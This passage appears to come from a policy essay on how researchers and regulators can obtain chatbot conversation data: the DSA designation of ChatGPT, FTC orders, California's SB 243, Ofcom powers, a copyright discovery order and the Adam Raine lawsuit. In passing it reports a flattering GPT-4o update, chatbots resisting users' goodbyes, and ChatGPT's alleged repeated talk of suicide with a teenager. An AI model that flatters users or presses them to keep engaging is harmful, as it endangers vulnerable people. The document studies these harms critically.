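The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a "Very Large Online Search Engine" in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (31 August 2026). Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026) reports that it was the first chatbot designated, and that OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, so researchers could not yet use Article 40 to get its data in December 2026. If the psychologist applied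 in the first week of January, the Irish regulator's normal deadline would fall in late April or early May.

*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports from a conference keynote that the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for large AI services. The label is odd, since many people use ChatGPT without searching for anything, and it could matter a great deal. ChatGPT searches the web when a woman asks it to find reviews of divorce lawyers, but it may answer without searching when she asks whether her husband is manipulating her. A study of influence would need the second conversation.

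Vermeulen and Lemoine say the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but they consider it unsettled whether chat is covered. They note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking and not for its private messaging, which would favour a narrow reading. But the Act requires companies to assess risks from a service's "related systems", which could include chat. The broader reading seems more sensible, since a single conversation can move between searching and chatting, and the same assistant writes both kinds of reply.

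The Commission applies a different test to assistants built into other products. *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* (Stieffatre, 2026) reports the Commission's view that AI models can fall under the Act if a designated service integrates them. That should cover Grok on X and Meta AI inside Facebook and Instagram, because all three are designated platforms, but it would not cover the separate Grok and Meta AI apps. Neither Claude nor companion apps such as Replika were on the list when the Commission added ChatGPT. Many companion apps may never reach 45 million users in the EU, so the law could miss some of the products that press users hardest to stay.

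### Replies that only one person sees

The right to public data is useful for studying social networks, where anyone can see millions of posts. It is much less useful for chatbots such as ChatGPT, which normally show a reply only to the person who asked. Grok is a partial exception, since it also replies publicly when X users tag it. Researchers can send a chatbot test messages, but these don't reveal what it tells other users. The developer can run classifiers on millions of real conversations whenever it likes. Researchers can fairly complain about this unequal access, and only access to internal data can resolve the complaint.

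How much that access will reveal depends partly on what counts as data. Annabell (*Regulating a floating signifier*, 2026) notes that neither the Act nor the delegated act defines the word, and argues that companies take advantage of this by offering only aggregated, anonymised and predefined figures. If OpenAI gave the psychologist only weekly totals of emotional conversations, she could not check the labels or follow anyone over time. She would need at least several months of labels linked to each user, and some of the text to check them against.

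The privacy objection is also stronger here than for donated histories, because Article 40 does not require each user's consent for access. This solves a serious sampling problem, since the data can include people who would never volunteer, such as someone who still believes his delusion. But those people wrote about their illnesses and marriages without agreeing to be studied, and a regulator's approval does not replace their consent.

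A secure system like the one suggested earlier for auditing Clio would reduce the risk and probably be enough for a study of dependence. But before reading any conversations, the psychologist should have to explain why she needs more than labels.

### Regulators that ask their own questions

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, the Commission or the responsible national regulator can also require a designated company to explain how it designs and tests its algorithms. OpenAI will also have to assess the risks ChatGPT poses to users' mental well-being and undergo an outside audit every year. These requirements will make it harder for the company to leave a question uninvestigated, as it could when it released the flattering GPT-4o update.

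In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent orders in September 2025 to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, and how they test for and monitor harm before and after release. The FTC can send such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

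The FTC published its questions, which are close to those a researcher would ask. The companies' answers go to the FTC, which has to keep trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of any public report. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear around the middle of 2029.

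From July 2027, California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, requires companies to report to the state each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The state will post data from these reports online. New York's law requires companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts, but doesn't require such reports.

A count of referrals is hard to interpret. If a company reports 10,000 one year and 20,000 the next, more of its users may be in distress, or it may have twice as many users or a classifier that misses fewer cases. A safer chatbot could easily have the higher count. The count also leaves out users who became dependent or deluded without mentioning suicide. California could make it more informative by also asking companies for their number of users and their classifier's error rate.

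Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has broader powers. Meta, WhatsApp, X and TikTok challenged its demands for information under the Online Safety Act, and a court dismissed their case on 30 October 2026. Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains that Ofcom decides what information it requires, and that the court will overturn that decision only if it is irrational. The court decides for itself whether a demand is proportionate, but general complaints about cost did not persuade it.

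The Act covers search services, which can include chatbots that search the web. Ofcom can demand information from anyone it believes has it or could generate it, so it might be able to make a company run a new analysis of its logs, such as counting how often its chatbot objects when a user says goodbye. Researchers would see only the results that Ofcom released.

### Twenty million conversations in a copyright case

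In November 2025, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give The New York Times and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A more senior judge upheld the order in January 2026. This is the largest set of private chatbot conversations that a court is known to have ordered a company to hand over. The publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their work, not whether it manipulates users.

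OpenAI had randomly sampled the conversations from those held between December 2022 and November 2024. They would be very useful for studying prevalence, because a pattern in one conversation in 100,000 would appear about 200 times, and people could read the text to check. But the court's confidentiality order lets only people working on the case see the logs. The sample also ends before the April 2025 update, and a random sample of conversations would contain complete histories for few people.

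Eleftheria Online reports that OpenAI and Anthropic say they usually remove a conversation from their servers within 30 days after a user deletes it, although OpenAI may keep it longer if the law requires. In May 2025, the court in the same case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and that duty lasted until September. A lawsuit can therefore save evidence that a company's retention policy would destroy, but it reduces privacy for users who thought their conversations were gone.

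### Chat histories in wrongful-death suits

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. In their complaint, they quote at length from his conversations with ChatGPT. They say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did, and that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

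OpenAI responded that the complaint quoted the conversations selectively, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both figures could be correct. A message telling someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so the 1,275 could include some of the replies OpenAI cites in its defence. The two counts don't show how the conversations affected him. Judging that would require reading the full history in order, but OpenAI filed its transcripts under seal.

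Cases like this are a poor sample for research. Someone has to come to serious harm, relatives have to find the conversations, and a lawyer has to think the case is worth bringing. The lawyer then chooses the most damaging passages, and the company chooses the most reassuring ones. Many cases settle before a trial brings out the rest. Eleftheria Online describes a newspaper's analysis of public records and local news reports, which found only about a dozen cases in two years that cited chatbot transcripts as evidence. Police or opposing lawyers had often found the conversations on users' own devices. This count is almost useless for estimating how many people chatbots harm.

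An authentic transcript produced as legal evidence can still prove what a chatbot told a particular person, and one case is enough to refute a company's claim that its product never says such things. If the complaint is right, the 377 flags would also show that OpenAI's systems had detected signs of danger while the conversations continued. That is evidence about what the company could have known, which donated chat histories cannot provide.

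Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal emails and test results, and make employees testify under oath. The public learned about Meta's Project Mercury that way. A suit against a chatbot developer could reveal A/B tests that increased return visits, which might be more informative than chat transcripts.

A jury in a civil case decides what is more likely than not, so it could reasonably find OpenAI responsible while remaining unsure whether the person would have lived without ChatGPT. That standard is appropriate for compensating a family, but a verdict would not show how great the risk is to anyone else.

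### No clear power to order an experiment

These routes mostly give access to information that a company already has or could produce from its records. The psychologist in Vienna could request the results of OpenAI's A/B tests, but if OpenAI never measured dependence in them, it would have no results on dependence to send her. Article 40 does not let her require OpenAI to rerun the test with a better measure, or to keep a random group of users on an older model for six months.

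Regulators have more leverage. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its global annual revenue for breaking the Act, so OpenAI would have some reason to listen if the Commission strongly hinted that it should test a feature. But it is not clear that either this threat or Ofcom's power to demand information would let a regulator order a randomised experiment on users. Creating such a power would call for care, because the state would be making a company experiment on people who had not agreed to it.

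A narrower rule would avoid most of that problem. Whenever a large developer ran an A/B test on its chatbot, the law could require it to measure signs of dependence and distress in both groups and keep the totals for vetted researchers. Users would face no experiments beyond those the company had already planned, and researchers would get data on outcomes they need that previously went unrecorded.
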